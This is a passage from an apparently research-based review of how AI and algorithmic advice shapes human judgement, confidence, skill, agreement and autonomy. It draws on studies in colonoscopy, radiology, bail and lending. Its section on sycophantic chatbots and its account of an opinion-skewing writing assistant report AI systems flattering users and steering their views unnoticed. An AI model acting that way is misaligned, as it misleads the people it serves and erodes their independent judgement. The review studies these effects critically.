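In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how bias can pass from people to an AI and back. They asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65 percent of the groups as sad.

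The network magnified the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose the answers are random except that 53 percent of them are "sad". The most accurate strategy is to predict "sad" every time, which is right 53 percent of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, it did that. A model that imitates people's yes-or-no decisions can therefore remove their noise but exaggerate their bias, which is a risk for the models of the judge described earlier.

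Another 50 people then judged faces, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. At the start, without the network, they said "sad" 50 percent of the time. By the last of six rounds with it, 61 percent of their first answers were "sad". People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no such drift. Because participants were still seeing the network's answers between cases, this experiment shows that advice on one case affects the next, but not that the effect lasts after the advice stops.

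Only one of Glickman and Sharot's three main experiments included a later test. Participants chose which of six people looked most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. They chose a white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 percent afterwards. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns, the figure went from 28 to 27 percent. Some participants may have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long such effects last.

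### Borrowed confidence

Advice can also change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80 percent. Without the AI, participants were right 64 percent of the time.

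Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank while people worked with the AI, and about 70 percent of that change remained in the last 40 predictions. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided everything while they watched.

Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Without this feedback, nearly four fifths of the shift in people's confidence towards the AI's remained after the AI was removed. With feedback, the shift was smaller initially, and what remained was small enough to be due to chance. Feedback probably helped because people could base their confidence on their own record.

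The change matters because people's confidence should match their own accuracy, not the AI's. Suppose Ruth is right 64 percent of the time but feels 72 percent sure, so she is overconfident by 8 points. If her confidence moves halfway to the AI's 80 percent, she becomes overconfident by 12 points, although her accuracy hasn't changed. About three quarters of the participants were like Ruth, overconfident but less confident than the AI. Before using the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards the correlation was close to zero.

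The experiment compared people only with their own starting point, since no group made all 120 predictions alone. People may simply have grown more confident with practice. Li and colleagues reply that accuracy did not improve, and that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. But people who score unusually high on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without an AI. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to an AI that expresses high or low confidence.

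### Lost skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

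These doctors still used the AI on some days and worked without it on others, because the centres switched it on and off rather than withdrawing it. They may have come to rely on its marks and searched less carefully when there were none.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The doctors also seem to have been busier, and haste could have reduced detection. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, with and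 without it, even after leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

The practical harm is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths, but the study included too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

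| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI altogether.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors took about two years to reach the final phase, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones less attentive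 doctors miss.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but three years of experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how both groups perform without it. Losing skill would also threaten autonomy, because people need competence to notice bad advice.

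### When assistance teaches

Advice can also leave people better at a task. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, then saw an algorithm's figure. When that figure was always correct, it served as feedback, and the average error in people's own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, it fell by about 3.6 points. When the algorithm overstated the percentage by 25 points, people's estimates rose by about 2 points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had equal influence.

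Doctors may learn from AI too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

The clearest warning comes from a field experiment in education, which Koch (2026) summarises in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. Bastani and colleagues gave some of 994 students a tutor based on the language model GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version did 48 percent better than the control group while they had it, but 17 percent worse in later tests without it. A version with safeguards meant to make students reason for themselves raised performance by 127 percent during practice and largely avoided the later harm. Unlike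 the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, this experiment had a control group without AI. It shows that people can fail to acquire a skill, which is different from losing one they already have.

People in the dots experiment had to make their own attempt before seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas students could ask the ordinary tutor to do the work for them. This may explain why only the people in the dots experiment learned from the help, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

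### Why trials can misstate the effect

If advice on one case changes how a person handles the next, a common kind of trial mismeasures the effect of the advice. In the bail trial by Imai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a single judge saw a risk score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones, and the researchers compared the two sets of decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that this comparison assumes that a score in one case has no effect on decisions in any other. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference".

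Raji and Liu doubt the assumption because people like to follow one routine. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may ignore them all to keep her decisions consistent. In one of their models, she follows the scores only if more than a certain share of her cases so far have come with them. They also model a judge who follows the scores less often when she receives more "high risk" warnings than she can act on, or as she sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

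Suppose a judge gets 70 of every 100 cases right if she never sees advice, and 78 if she always sees it. The true benefit of giving her advice in every case is then 8 more correct cases per 100. A trial gives her advice in half of her cases, chosen at random. The table shows how many cases per 100 she gets right in each half.

| How the judge reacts | Without advice | With advice | Benefit measured |
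|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each case separately | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Learns from the advice and applies the lessons elsewhere | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Becomes careless when there is no advice | 64 | 78 | 14 |
| Follows advice only if it comes with more than 60 percent of cases | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The trial measures the benefit of advice correctly only in the first row. In the second, it understates the benefit of good advice because the advice has also improved the decisions made without it. In the third, it overstates the benefit because the advice has made those decisions worse. In the last, the trial shows no benefit, although the judge would follow the advice if she always had it.

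The Polish colonoscopy centres used their on-off schedule for a randomised trial of the AI's benefits. If using the AI did lower the doctors' unaided detection rate from 28 to 22 percent, comparing days with and without it would overstate its benefit by six percentage points, because that part of the gain would only offset the harm it caused. The admissions experiment described earlier has a related weakness. Officers saw a mixture of scores from two models, so the results cannot show what would have happened if they had used one model's scores for every applicant.

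A better trial would randomise judges, so that some receive advice in every case and others in none. Researchers could also give a third group advice in half of its cases, to measure how much the effect depends on exposure. Raji and Liu note that economists already use such designs, for example to study help for job seekers, but that researchers have rarely applied them to decision aids.

However, such trials need many judges. Suppose 20 judges take part, 10 with advice and 10 without, and their usual accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of √(36 ÷ 10 + 36 ÷ 10), or about 2.7 points, however many cases each judge decides. A benefit of 8 points would be clear, but one of 3 could easily be chance. Recording each judge's accuracy before the trial would reduce this uncertainty, because researchers could then compare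 how much each judge changed.

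## Does algorithmic advice make people more consistent, and with whom?

Suppose Ruth values an apartment at $600,000 and Omar values it at $800,000. A program then shows both of them an estimate of $900,000, and each gives it a weight of 0.5.

| | Before the advice | After the advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $600,000 | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| Omar | $800,000 | $850,000 | $50,000 |
| Gap between them | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

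The gap between Ruth and Omar has halved, but Ruth has moved $150,000 from her own standard. If she valued an identical apartment at $600,000 last week, her two valuations now differ by more than hers and Omar's do. An office that measures only agreement between people would still call the program a success.

Estimates can also become less accurate as they move closer together. If the apartment sells for $700,000, the advice has halved Ruth's error but raised Omar's from $100,000 to $150,000, so their mean squared error has risen by a quarter.

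When two people give the same weight w to the same advice, the gap between their estimates shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, whatever the advice is. Even an absurd estimate of $5 million would have halved the gap between Ruth and Omar if both had given it a weight of 0.5. Greater agreement is therefore not evidence that the advice was good.

### The apartment-price experiment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in the experiment that Ruth's first apartment came from. After estimating the prices, participants reviewed their estimates under one of five conditions. In the simplest condition, they looked at their estimates again one by one. In another, they also saw a machine's estimate of each price.

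The researchers also tried a less direct method. An algorithm found pairs of apartments that a participant had priced in the opposite order from the majority, and showed them side by side for review. If most people priced a large apartment above a small one beside the subway, and Ruth did the reverse, she would see those two together and could change either price.

People revised 29 percent of their estimates when they just reviewed them, 39 percent when they reviewed the conflicting pairs and 67 percent when they saw the machine's estimates. The pairs brought estimates about $26,000 closer to the group average, and the machine's estimates brought them about $122,000 closer. Both methods also improved accuracy more than plain review did, and the machine's estimates improved it most. Choosing the pairs requires only other people's estimates, so an organisation could use them where nobody knows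 the correct answers.

Telling participants that their ordering conflicted with the majority's had no additional effect, which suggests that they were not revising their prices simply to conform. But people can still move towards a majority view they are never told about if that view determines which of their answers they reconsider.

Suppose Ruth orders 100 pairs of apartments and agrees with the majority on 80, and that she reverses any ordering 10 percent of the time when she looks again. If she reviews all 100 pairs, she reverses about 8 orderings that matched the majority's and 2 that did not, so her agreement falls to 74. If she reviews only the 20 on which she differs, she reverses about 2 and her agreement rises to 82. She has learned nothing in either case. Her agreement rises in the second review because she looks again only at pairs on which she differs from the majority, so her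 occasion noise can only move her towards it.

Choosing pairs by the majority's view therefore steers people, even if every question is neutral. Someone who values the subway for good reasons would repeatedly be asked to defend that view, while the majority's own doubtful orderings would go unexamined. A consistency check would instead choose pairs in which Ruth's prices conflict with each other.

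Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure self-consistency. They measured agreement between people, and the effect of advice on that agreement may depend on the task, since they found no significant effect on consistency in a pilot with court risk data.

### Converging on the algorithm

If algorithmic advice makes people agree, they may be agreeing on the correct answer or only on the algorithm's output. Studies of medical images have found both.

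Pathologists assess breast tumours partly by estimating the share of cells that contain Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* reports that their intraclass correlation rose from 0.74 without AI to 1.00 with it. This measure is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between cases, so 1.00 means that the pathologists gave practically identical scores. Medical students went from 0.78 to 0.99. Near-perfect agreement among both novices and specialists most likely means that both groups were reporting the software's figure. That may be an improvement if the software counts cells well, but the agreement does not show that it does.

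In *Improving assessment of lesions in longitudinal CT scans*, three readers outlined lesions by hand and with AI suggestions. The researchers scored how much the outlines overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

| Median overlap between | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reader 1 and the reference outline | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reader 2 and the reference outline | 0.82 | 0.83 |
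| Reader 3 and the reference outline | 0.81 | 0.80 |

For more than half of the lesions, the first two readers accepted the suggested outline unchanged. They typically came to agree perfectly with each other, but how closely they matched the reference outline hardly changed. Someone who saw only the first row of the table would greatly overestimate what the AI achieved.

Pathologists in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* seem to have combined the AI's assessments with their own. The study measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance as the model stability score in the kidney studies does. Average agreement between pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736 with AI. Their agreement with the reference diagnoses averaged 0.73 with AI, while the AI alone scored 0.675. If they had all copied the AI, they would also have scored 0.675, so they must have rejected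 some of its mistakes.

People can also come to agree more with an algorithm without agreeing more with each other. In *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence*, pathologists scored breast tumours for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. Seeing the AI's scores raised their agreement with the AI from 71.6 to 80.6 percent, but agreement among the pathologists went from 0.77 to 0.74, a difference well within the margin of error.

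This result could occur if some people rely on the advice more than others. Suppose Ruth and Omar both value an apartment at $600,000 and then see an estimate of $900,000. Ruth gives the estimate a weight of 0.5 and moves to $750,000, while Omar ignores it and stays at $600,000. They agreed before seeing the estimate and now differ by $150,000. An organisation that introduces one program for everyone may therefore replace differences in how people judge cases with differences in how much they trust the program.

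### Which disagreements disappear

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) measured separately how closely people agreed on when an event in a video begins and on what it means. An editor might welcome closer agreement about the timing but be less glad if people stopped disagreeing about the meaning. Eighteen volunteers each labelled ten ambiguous clips, many resembling surveillance footage. They marked when events started and ended, named them and said whether they were normal or abnormal. For five of the clips, they started from an AI's suggestions, which they could change.

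Agreement between people, again corrected for chance, was 0.67 with the suggestions and 0.62 without them. The increase seems to have come mostly from closer agreement on timing. The spread of start times was 27 percent smaller with the suggestions, and the spread of end times was 42 percent smaller. The variety of event names hardly changed (1.17 with and 1.18 without, on a standard diversity measure), and the variety of normal and abnormal labels fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. However, people differed more with the suggestions in how many separate events they marked.

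The volunteers changed the label on half of the suggested segments and left only 24 percent untouched, so they were not passively accepting the suggestions. They may still have been adjusting the AI's version of events instead of forming their own. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that their study was too small to rule out subtle changes in interpretation, such as the loss of a minority view. The study also provides no evidence on self-consistency, because nobody labelled the same clip twice.

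### Chatbots that take a person's side

A program that gives everyone the same estimate makes their judgements more alike. A chatbot could have the opposite effect, because it tends to support each person's opinions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If Ruth leans towards a low price and Omar towards a high one, a sycophantic chatbot might push Ruth's estimate lower and Omar's higher.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 people and 30 decisions, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Each participant faced ten of these. They first reported which way they leaned, then made some decisions alone and others after chatting with an AI for a few minutes.

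The chatbot was sycophantic, in that about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Talking to it still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, so the chat removed roughly a fifth of the gap. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chat would drive people apart.

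Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot still gave people useful information, including arguments against their leaning, and that regular users have learned to discount its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people became somewhat more accurate after the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. These instructions raised the share of supportive considerations to 77 percent and almost eliminated the convergence, but people did not move further apart than they would have without a chat.

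When a decision has no correct answer, it is harder to tell whether convergence was an improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between these decisions and the objective tasks. If two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger end up closer together, they may have each noticed a consideration they care about, or they may have adopted a standard of reasonable giving from the chatbot. Participants were more confident after the chat that they had made the best decision for themselves. This is weak evidence that they had noticed something they care about, because Shaw and Nave's participants were also more confident with an AI that was wrong half the time.

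The experiment also does not show how sycophancy affects self-consistency, since participants faced each decision only once. A person's leaning can depend on mood, so if Ruth feels generous on Monday and stingy on Thursday, a chatbot that supports her leaning each day may strengthen both moods and widen the difference between her two decisions. An adviser that disagreed with her on one of the two days might make her more consistent.

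### The same bias for everyone

Human advisers vary, and this may offer some protection against a bad one. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, explored this idea in a computer simulation. Four officers wandered among 1,000 residents and decided whether to detain each person they met. Before each decision, an officer had a belief between 0 and 1 about whether the resident was guilty, received advice and revised the belief:

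belief after advice = (belief before advice)^β + noise

The officer detained anyone whose result was at least 0.5. A β of 1 was neutral, a β below 1 pushed officers towards detaining people, and a β above 1 pushed them towards letting people go. Advice from an algorithm had no noise, while advice from a colleague added a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction.

Suppose the advice leans towards detention, with a β of 0.5. It raises an officer's belief from 0.36 to 0.6, and the officer detains the resident. If officers' initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they detain everyone for whom that belief was at least 0.25, which is 75 percent of the people they meet, compared with 50 percent under neutral advice. If the advice has the same bias but the maximum noise, spread evenly, the formula gives 67 percent. In this example, noise undoes about a third of the effect of the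 bias.

Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied describe this as officers returning to their prior beliefs when advice is noisy. But in their formula, noise can also override a belief. With neutral advice and no noise, an officer whose belief is 0.1 never detains the resident, but with maximum noise she does so 10 percent of the time. Noise protects by making decisions more random, which helps only if the advice is so biased that following it would do more harm than the random errors.

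They also found that removing noise from the advice did not make the total number of detentions vary less between runs of the simulation, because that variation came from who happened to meet whom. They present this as a challenge to the idea that algorithms reduce noise, but totals are a poor measure of consistency. Noisy advice could lead officers to detain one of two identical residents and release the other, and the total could still be the same in every run. The simulation did not test whether officers would treat the same resident the same way on two occasions.

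The result is still relevant to the choice between many human advisers and one algorithm. A hundred colleagues with different prejudices will push decisions in different directions, so some of their errors will cancel out. If everyone consults one biased program, it will push all their decisions in the same direction, and people may miss the bias because they increasingly agree with each other.

### Judges and risk scores

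Courts seem a promising place for consistent advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on criminal courts, including a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of how judges decide bail without algorithmic advice. Judges released defendants with a predicted 75 percent risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest, which suggests that strict and lenient judges differed in more than the level of risk they would accept.

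Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Following this model would have reduced crime more than following the judges, which resembles Goldberg's finding that models of clinicians tended to outperform the clinicians. Some of the judges' errors therefore seem to come from applying their own rules inconsistently.

Risk scores have changed decisions only modestly, as in the bail trial by Imai and colleagues. That trial could not show whether scores make different judges' decisions more similar, because it followed a single judge.

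Judges override the scores for different reasons, which makes agreement harder. Angelova and colleagues, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss, found that some judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by noticing useful details such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although having such an address predicted little about a defendant's conduct. If each judge overrides the same score by a personal rule, the score will remove only part of the difference between judges. Forbidding overrides would remove more of it, but would also stop the better judges from using what they know.

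Most of the court studies in the review measured detention, reoffending, accuracy or racial disparities. They do not show whether a judge who sees risk scores treats similar defendants more alike than before. A judge could become much more consistent while detaining the same number of people, so an unchanged detention rate does not show whether consistency changed.

### Do people agree more with themselves?

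Advice can make people more consistent with themselves even if it doesn't make their own judgement any steadier. Suppose Ruth values an apartment on Monday and then, without recognising it, values it again on Thursday.

| Advice on the two days | Weight she gives it | Her two answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $620,000 and $580,000 | $40,000 |
| $900,000 both times | 0.5 both times | $760,000 and $740,000 | $20,000 |
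| $900,000 both times | 0.5, then 0 | $760,000 and $580,000 | $180,000 |
| $900,000, then $700,000 | 0.5 both times | $760,000 and $640,000 | $120,000 |

In the second row, her two answers differ by half as much as they would without advice, because she has moved both towards the same number. This only works if she receives the same advice and relies on it equally each time. If she trusts the program only on some days, or its estimate changes after an update, the advice can make her less consistent than she was without it.

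Testing directly whether advice makes people more consistent with themselves requires them to judge the same cases at least twice with advice and twice without. In *Effect of AI-assisted software on inter- and intra-observer variability*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) had six junior radiologists in Beijing estimate the maturity of children's bones from X-rays, with and without AI, and repeat the estimates four weeks later. On the main measure, the correlation between a doctor's two sets of readings rose for all six doctors, from a range of 0.79 to 0.95 without AI to a range of 0.96 to 0.99 with it. Their average error also fell, from 0.61 to 0.38 years.

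The doctors' average correlation rose from 0.86 without AI to 0.98 with it. By this measure, inconsistency fell from about 14 percent of the variation in their readings to about 2 percent. A doctor who moved 60 percent of the way towards the same software estimate on both occasions would show about this much improvement, even if her own readings were no steadier. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the doctors were reading the X-rays more steadily or mainly adopting the software's estimates.

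*Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* provides some evidence about how algorithmic advice affects people's own standards. Seven readers sorted mammograms by breast tissue density, and agreement, again measured by kappa, rose on every comparison.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four categories: with themselves | 0.834 | 0.950 |
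| Four categories: with each other | 0.698 | 0.882 |
| Two categories: with themselves | 0.892 | 0.971 |
| Two categories: with each other | 0.773 | 0.956 |

Readers with personal standards should agree with themselves more than with their colleagues. Without AI they did, by 0.136 with four categories and 0.119 with two. With AI, these differences shrank to 0.068 and 0.015. The readers had become more self-consistent, but their standards had become much less distinct, as would happen if they were all adopting the software's standard. Five of the seven readers matched the software in at least 97 percent of cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because differences also tend to shrink as agreement scores approach the maximum of 1.

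*Cardiothoracic ratio measurement using artificial intelligence*, a study of heart size on chest X-rays, found a smaller improvement. When the same person repeated a measurement, the results typically varied by 1.51 percent by hand and 1.10 percent with AI.

Other medical studies use the term "intraobserver agreement" differently, to mean how closely a person's judgements with AI match their earlier judgements without it. A high score means that the person's judgements changed little with AI. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six radiologists barely changed their scores when they had AI support (kappa was at least 0.965 for each of them). Agreement between the radiologists did not improve either, at 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it.

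In *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025) had readers score how clean the bowel was, from 0 to 9, in 25 videos from swallowed capsule cameras. Two to six months later, the readers scored the same videos with AI support. Their scores fell by 1.46 points on average, and agreement between readers fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The experienced readers' new scores still closely matched their old ones, but half of the less experienced readers showed little or no agreement with their earlier scores.

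Besides giving advice, the AI in this study showed readers mainly the six dirtiest images from each section of the bowel instead of the whole video, so lower scores with AI support are unsurprising. A system can therefore move people away from their own standards by choosing what they look at, without recommending an answer.

The direct evidence on whether advice makes people more self-consistent comes mainly from a few small studies of medical images. People's repeated readings of the same image agreed more closely when they used AI, but none of the studies distinguished steadier judgement from copying the same advice each time. A shared standard is also usually desirable in such tasks, since a child's bones have the same maturity whoever reads the X-ray. There seem to be no comparable experiments on bail, hiring or moral choices such as the kidney decisions, where it matters most whose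 standard people become consistent with.

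## When does following advice cost a person their autonomy?

Radiologists who adopt a program's standard for the maturity of a child's bones give up nothing worth keeping, but other cases are harder. Suppose Nora, a loan officer, reads a baker's application and puts the chance of default at 6 percent. She approves loans when that chance is below 10 percent, so she plans to approve this one. Then a program displays a risk score of 14 percent, and she turns the baker down. The score may have given her a good reason to change her mind, or she may have stopped deciding for herself.

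Buijsman and colleagues treat autonomy as something a person has in a particular domain, so Nora could lose it in lending and keep it everywhere else. They focus on the person who uses the system, whereas most earlier work dealt with the people being assessed, such as job candidates and prisoners seeking parole.

### Knowing when to doubt the system

Their argument about competence starts from ordinary tools. Someone digging with a shovel attends to the ground, not the shovel, until a crack in the handle makes her stop and inspect it. Trained users can also notice signs of trouble with complicated machines. A radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and pauses the scan because the image would be inaccurate. Skilled use depends on switching, at the right moments, from relying on a tool to examining it.

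AI systems rarely give such signs. They are less reliable on cases unlike their training data, and they can pick up patterns that do not hold elsewhere, as when an image classifier mistakes other bright yellow objects for bananas. But Nora's 14 percent looks the same whether the program's training data included thousands of bakeries or none. A confidence rating may not help, because a slight change to the input can produce a wildly wrong answer that is still rated near certain. How certain Nora feels then no longer matches how good her decisions are, and she cannot tell when following the score serves her aims. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence, and so of autonomy, even if nobody has pressured her.

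The loss of autonomy can grow over time. The evidence that professionals lose skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but if Nora's skill did fade, she would be less able to check the score. Buijsman and colleagues also expect people to lose confidence in their unaided judgement and so become slower to overrule the system.

However, human advisers also fail without warning, since a tired colleague can sound as sure as a rested one. People who know a case well can sometimes spot bad advice without a warning. The child protection workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study were less likely to follow risk scores that the system had miscalculated. The argument is therefore strongest when a person has little information besides the score.

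### Values that shift unnoticed

Authenticity usually depends on whether a decision fits the values a person holds at the time. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who wants to treat 250 applicants fairly and uses a program to narrow them down to five or six. If the program is biased, she has acted against her own values without knowing it.

They add that her values may have changed, so it also matters how she came to hold them. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a change authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimum condition, that she must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits the commitments that matter most to her.

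Their main evidence that such changes can go unnoticed is a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned further towards that side than those of a control group. Only 10 percent of participants whose existing opinion matched the bias detected it, and 30 percent of those whose opinion it contradicted.

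Buijsman and colleagues also cite Vicente and Matute's finding that people kept making an AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help. They propose from this evidence that small shifts accumulate over many interactions until a person holds values she would once have rejected. Neither experiment tested whether this happens. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions after one writing task, and Vicente and Matute studied errors in classifying tissue samples, not changes in values.

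If values do shift in this way, the damage may be harder to undo than a loss of skill. Removing the system is sometimes enough to restore a skill, but a person whose values have changed may see nothing to restore, because she now judges by her new values.

### Harmless losses

Buijsman and colleagues concede that some losses of autonomy do not matter. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an AI's help than she did alone. Depending on a technology for one task often leaves people better able to pursue their larger goals. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious.

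In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary more precisely. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing power over her life. By this standard, Nora can safely forget how to calculate monthly repayments by hand, but not what a sound business looks like, because she needs that knowledge to recognise an absurd score.

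### Deference as a choice

On the opposing view, following a better-informed adviser can be a way of exercising autonomy. A hiker who uses a map to reach a summit has still chosen the summit herself, even though she did not survey the land and cannot check most of the map. If she insisted on finding her own way, she would be more self-sufficient but less likely to get there. The same is true of a patient who lets a doctor choose the antibiotic. If autonomy required people to verify everything they rely on, nobody would be autonomous.

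This view also offers a reply to the argument about failure signals. Patients usually cannot tell when a doctor is wrong either, so they rely largely on licensing, second opinions and lawsuits as checks. A bank could likewise compare its risk scores with actual defaults every month and withdraw the program if the scores proved unreliable. Nora could then have good reason to trust the scores even if she could not spot a bad one herself. She still would not know which scores were wrong, just as a patient cannot tell from a medical licence which of a doctor's decisions are mistaken.

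Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that deference is a problem only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's own values. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This control could harm the patient, and medicine tries to limit that risk by training doctors in ethics and requiring them to respect patients' autonomy.

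The case for deferring to an adviser is strongest when the adviser knows more about how to reach a goal, and weaker when the advice also settles which goal to pursue. A doctor can say that a treatment adds eight months of life on average and causes constant nausea, but whether the months are worth the nausea depends on the patient. The patient can still ask the doctor to choose for her, as long as she knows she is handing over a judgement about values.

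A recommendation can hide the risk limit used to produce it. Suppose the program, like Nora, had put the baker's risk at 6 percent, but its designers had set the limit at 5 percent and the screen showed only "decline". Nora would think the program had information against the baker, when its estimate matched hers and only its limit was stricter. If the screen had shown only the percentage, she could have chosen the limit herself.

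### Persuasion or manipulation

Even freely chosen deference can reduce a person's autonomy if the adviser manipulates them. According to Buijsman and colleagues, some philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's intentions, while others also count carelessness about how the influence works. It may be easier to look at the influence itself. The table applies three possible tests to four versions of Nora's case, all of which end with her turning the baker down.

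| What moves Nora | Does it work through reasons? | Can she notice it? | Would she endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen lists two missed payments that her file left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The seller prints high scores in red because red makes officers decline more often | No | She sees the colour but not its effect | Probably not |
| Lending against the score requires a supervisor's signature, and she wants to avoid the trouble | Not reasons about the baker | Yes | Perhaps |
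| After a year of high scores for one district, she distrusts everyone who applies from there | Only if the scores were accurate | Only by comparing old and new decisions | Unclear, because her standards have changed |

A score without an explanation can pass the test of reasons. If 14 of every 100 past applicants with this score defaulted, the score is evidence about the baker. The test works less well when someone has picked true reasons for their effect. If the screen listed only the facts that count against the baker, Nora could reason well from each of them and still reach a conclusion that the full file would not support.

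Buijsman and colleagues' minimum condition, that an influence be detectable in principle, excludes little because almost any influence meets it. Requiring people to notice every influence would be too strict, since Nora probably picked up some of her good judgement from colleagues without realising it. A compromise is to ask whether she could find out about the influence from the information she has.

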